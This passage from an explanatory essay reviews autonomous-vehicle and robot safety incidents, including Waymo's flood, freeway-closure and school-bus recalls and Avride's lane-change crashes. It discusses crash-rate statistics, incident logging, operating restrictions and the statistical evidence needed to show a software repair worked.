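Cruise's first crash report to NHTSA omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A reader of that report would have concluded that the car had braked for the pedestrian after another driver knocked them into its path, and that it needed no repair.

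### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

The obstacle model included the hazard, so the fault was in the rule for responding to it. On faster roads, the car might slow for such water without stopping. Waymo doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that most water on roads is shallow and a car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind. A single rule for puddles and floods will be wrong for one of them unless the software can estimate depth, which is hard to judge from the surface.

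Waymo responded the same day by using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high flood risk. In May, videos showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. The company then suspended service in six cities, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. The restriction, which depended on knowing where floods would occur, had not kept those two cars out of the water, and the cars still lacked a reliable response to an unforeseen flood.

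### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's next recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of cars entering these zones. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The report mentions no crashes.

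Waymo says some of its robotaxis entered freeway construction zones because the software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause is a conflict between limits on the car's behaviour. In *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger told CBS News that his car sped up as it passed construction signs and that police chased it.

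A collision checker can't find this fault by measuring distances. The gap between two freeway cones is much wider than a car, so the path between them is free. Drivers treat a row of cones as a wall because they know what the row means. Software could do the same by drawing a line from cone to cone in the obstacle model, much as *TOPGN* draws a wall across a pane of glass, but it would first have to recognise the cones as a row.

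The new software slows the car when it may be in a construction zone and gives these zones higher priority. Waymo's cars returned to the freeways from 25 June. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reported that the cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California barred them from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving throughout the United States. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company had not completed a remedy by 20 November.

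The June repair may have failed, or the autumn incidents may have had new causes. One car, for instance, tried to get round a rolling roadblock, in which police cars slow all the traffic behind them. Knowing which explanation is right helps engineers find the fault, but road workers face the same danger either way. The company should therefore judge the repair by whether cars still enter closed lanes, not only by whether the original fault has gone.

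On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another about police officers who direct traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo car had stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The car should have stayed stopped until the officer withdrew the instruction, but it appears to have treated the instruction as over once the officer was out of sight.

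### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo programmed its cars to do this and to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains how its cars' rule to stop for school buses came into conflict with their rule not to impede other vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicted what other vehicles intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to stop impeding it. Both rules had existed before the release without producing this behaviour. Testing the new prediction method and the stopping rule separately might have missed the problem.

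Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus on 22 September. The company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It noted that no collisions had occurred and that the sensors and software for avoiding people worked normally while the cars passed the buses. That is somewhat reassuring, but the law requires drivers to stop because a child can appear from behind a bus too late for anyone to brake. Austin's school district, Austin ISD, wrote to Waymo that it had counted 19 such passings since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

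Five of the 19 incidents came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the correction, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. That delay can't explain an incident on 12 January 2026, described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

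The car responded correctly at first, but the fallback overrode that response. A safer design would let remote workers add restrictions freely but require stronger evidence, such as a second worker's agreement, before they could remove one. The drawback is that a car would occasionally wait a long time behind a bus with a stuck stop arm.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began re-examining the repair in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency found that most of the incidents happened after the repair date. The Straits Times reported that Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026.

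### Avride's crashes with an operator on board

Avride runs robotaxis in Dallas and Austin with an operator in the driver's seat. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. Crash videos show the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and hitting stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. In all 16 crashes, the automated system was driving while the operator supervised, but only one report mentions an operator trying to intervene (Jones, 2026, *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*).

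Avride's recall of 223 vehicles suggests why the operators prevented so little. The company says in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that its cars could swerve or merge with little warning, which left operators too little time to take over. If a car moves sideways at 1 m/s towards another car 1 m away, the operator has one second to notice, understand and steer, which is less than many people need. Operators can correct slow mistakes, such as a wrong turn, but a trial that relies on them to prevent sudden ones is less protected than it appears.

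Avride says three software updates, which it finished installing on 27 April, had already resolved the fault. The updates stop the car from changing lanes when the software identifies a possible conflict. Avride reached this conclusion only in August, after reviewing its crashes, near misses and disengagements (occasions when the automated system stopped driving). The filing gives no rate of unsafe lane changes before and after the updates. It also covers only sideways movements, while NHTSA's investigation includes stationary objects and traffic ahead.

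### What a geometric check could have caught

| Incident | Where the safeguards failed | Could a check of shapes and distances have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Prediction, braking, operator | Yes, by tracking movement regardless of the object's classification |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Fallback | No, because the woman was under the car |
| Waymo, flooded roads | Rule for responding | No, because the depth was unknown |
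| Waymo, closed lanes | Recognition and priorities | No, because the gaps between cones were free |
| Waymo, officer's signal | Memory of an instruction | Partly, by allowing for vehicles hidden behind the obstruction |
| Waymo, school buses | Conflicting rules, remote worker | No, because the path past the bus was free |
| Avride, lane changes | Planning, too little warning | Mostly, if the sensors had located the other vehicle |

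In four of the seven rows, a robot with a perfect obstacle model and collision checker could still have done the same thing. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate the share of all failures that geometric checks would miss. But they suggest that a company that investigates only collisions will overlook a large class of faults, since most of the closed-lane and school-bus incidents involved no contact.

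### Robots that are not cars

Driverless cars dominate this record partly because NHTSA orders manufacturers and operators to report certain incidents, including crashes, that involve automated vehicles on public roads. The order doesn't cover factory arms, warehouse robots or humanoids in homes.

American employers must report deaths and severe injuries at work to the safety authorities, but finding the accidents that involved robots takes some effort. In a study published in 2023, Larry Layne of NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety, searched records of fatal injuries for keywords and found 41 deaths involving robots between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths, and in 78% a robot struck the person while moving under its own power, often during maintenance. The study period ended before mobile robots became common in warehouses. Layne also couldn't calculate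 a death rate, because nobody recorded how many hours people spent near robots.

Less serious injuries are harder to trace to robots. A warehouse's injury log may list a bruised leg but not that a robot caused it, or a strained back but not that robots had raised the pace of work.

Most public information about delivery robot failures comes from videos and local news, as with the broken bus shelters in Chicago. Even less is public about humanoids. In November 2025, a former head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoids, sued the company. He claimed that it had dismissed him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure rejected the claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. No court had tested either account when the case became public. Without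 the lawsuit, the alleged malfunction would probably never have become public.

The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* is part of a private register of incidents with commercial robots, compiled from published sources. The register makes cases easier to find, but it can't include injuries that nobody made public. A small number of reports about humanoids could therefore mean that they are safe, that few work near people, or that companies don't disclose incidents. To tell these explanations apart, regulators would need every operator to report injuries, near misses and the hours each type of robot spent near people.

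### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo's crash record is the best argument that these incidents are exceptions. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the company claims its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. Analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that its cars are safer. The gap between its cars and human drivers in Waymo's figures up to June 2026 is also too large to be due to chance.

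The average crash rate for human drivers includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't show that a Waymo car is safer than an alert driver in a new one. Police also never hear about many minor crashes between human drivers, so researchers adjust the human figures upwards, and the result depends on the adjustment. If they multiply the recorded human rate by 1.5 and find that robotaxis have 80% fewer crashes, the reduction without the adjustment would be 70%. The adjustment matters much less for serious injuries, because few go unrecorded.

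These objections reduce Waymo's advantage but are unlikely to remove it. A more important limitation is that the comparison counts crashes, and an unacceptably dangerous habit may cause too few to affect the crash rate. Austin's school district recorded about 1.5 illegal passings a week. If one in a thousand hit a child, the city would have one such collision in about 670 school weeks, or more than 18 years.

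Software faults can also affect many cars at once. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver usually doesn't, but seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on the same day. An average over 271 million miles is a poor measure of how much harm a shared fault could do in one night.

A low crash rate is good evidence that a fleet is safe overall. That is a reason to keep the fleet running while engineers repair a specific fault, but the crash rate isn't evidence that the fault is harmless.

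### What a fleet should log

Without the record of changing classifications, the Tempe investigators might have concluded that the sensors never detected Herzberg. A useful log makes it possible to answer the six questions:

| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Each object's position, classification and predicted path | Whether the software missed, discounted or mispredicted it |
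| Commands before and after each filter, and the rule that took priority | Whether two limits were in conflict |
| Braking requested and braking achieved | Whether the robot responded late or weakly |
| Questions to remote staff, the images they had and their answers | Whether the fallback caused the harm |
| Versions of the software, map and settings | Whether the robot had the repair |
| Number of encounters, including uneventful ones | How often the failure occurs |

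The last row is the easiest to neglect. Twelve citations could mean that a car fails once in 20 encounters with school buses or once in 20,000.

Storing all of a robot's sensor data is often impractical. A car whose sensors produce 1 gigabyte per second would record 36 terabytes in a ten-hour day. The car can instead keep the last minute of data in temporary storage and save it permanently after a trigger, such as contact, hard braking or an operator's intervention. Twenty of these one-minute recordings take up 1.2 terabytes.

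However, triggers that depend on the robot's own perception miss the events it failed to notice. For example, a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one won't save the recording. The fleet's operator should also save randomly chosen minutes of recording for people to review, and give outsiders an easy way to report problems. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the cars passing them, so the evidence didn't depend on the cars' own software.

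### When to restrict operation

A restriction is most useful when the possible harm is severe, the same fault could affect the whole fleet, and the operator can identify the risky conditions in advance. The school-bus fault met all three conditions. If children travel by bus for three hours a day on 180 days a year, keeping the cars off the streets at those times would idle them for about 6% of the year and avoid nearly all encounters with stopped buses.

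Austin's school district asked for such a pause. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to. A Waymo car drove past a bus in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, so the company had not fully paused operations that morning.

Restrictions cost money and also put some passengers at greater risk, because those passengers will travel with human drivers instead. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles and its own cars about 0.01, so moving a million miles of trips to human drivers would add about 0.2 serious crashes on average. This is a reason to limit restrictions to the dangerous conditions. If the operator can't identify those conditions reliably, as with the floods, a wider pause is safer.

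The operator should also decide beforehand what would justify lifting the restriction. After the entries in Phoenix in April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. Seven cars entered closed lanes the following month. Waymo then set a stricter condition, keeping the restriction until it could identify and address the root causes.

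### Showing that a repair worked

Engineers can begin by replaying the recorded incident with the new software. The repair has failed if the car still drives past the bus, and if the car waits, the result is encouraging only for that recording. A replay also becomes unrealistic once the car behaves differently from how it did in the recording, because the recorded road users can't react to it. Engineers then need a simulator with variations of the scene, such as a bus on a bend or one half hidden by a lorry. They should also rerun older tests, since the school-bus fault came from a change to another part of the software.

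The next step is to count failures in service after every robot has the repair. If failures were independent and occurred at an average rate of λ per week before the repair, the chance of seeing none in *T* weeks at that rate would be *e*^(−λ*T*). At Austin's rate of 1.5 a week, the chance of two school weeks without a failure would be 5%, so two such weeks would be reasonable evidence of some improvement. To show with the same confidence that the rate had fallen by at least 90%, the city would need 20 school weeks without a failure, which is more than half a school year.

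Encounters are a better measure than weeks, because the number of encounters per week changes as fleets grow and schools close for the summer. If cars used to fail once in every 200 encounters with stopped school buses, 600 encounters without a failure would rule out the old rate, and 6,000 would show a tenfold improvement.

The same reasoning applies to Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March. Austin had roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November. If nobody recorded a violation in those weeks, the rate there has probably fallen by about 90%. But somebody has to record a violation and issue a penalty for there to be a citation, so some violations may have gone uncited. The period without citations also began more than four months after the November 2025 repair, so it is better evidence for whatever Waymo changed later than for that repair. NHTSA found that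 most incidents came after the repair date, which is evidence against the original repair, though a proper comparison would require the number of encounters before and after it.

The 13 freeway entries happened on only three dates, and cars that pass the same badly marked closure are likely to make the same mistake. Waymo should therefore count closures instead of cars, just as a trial team should count stations instead of runs. Even then, a period without incidents is evidence only about the kinds of closure the cars met. The autumn incidents in the freeway recall began on 1 October, 14 weeks after Waymo's cars returned to the freeways, so an engineer who looked at the record in September could have concluded that the repair had worked.
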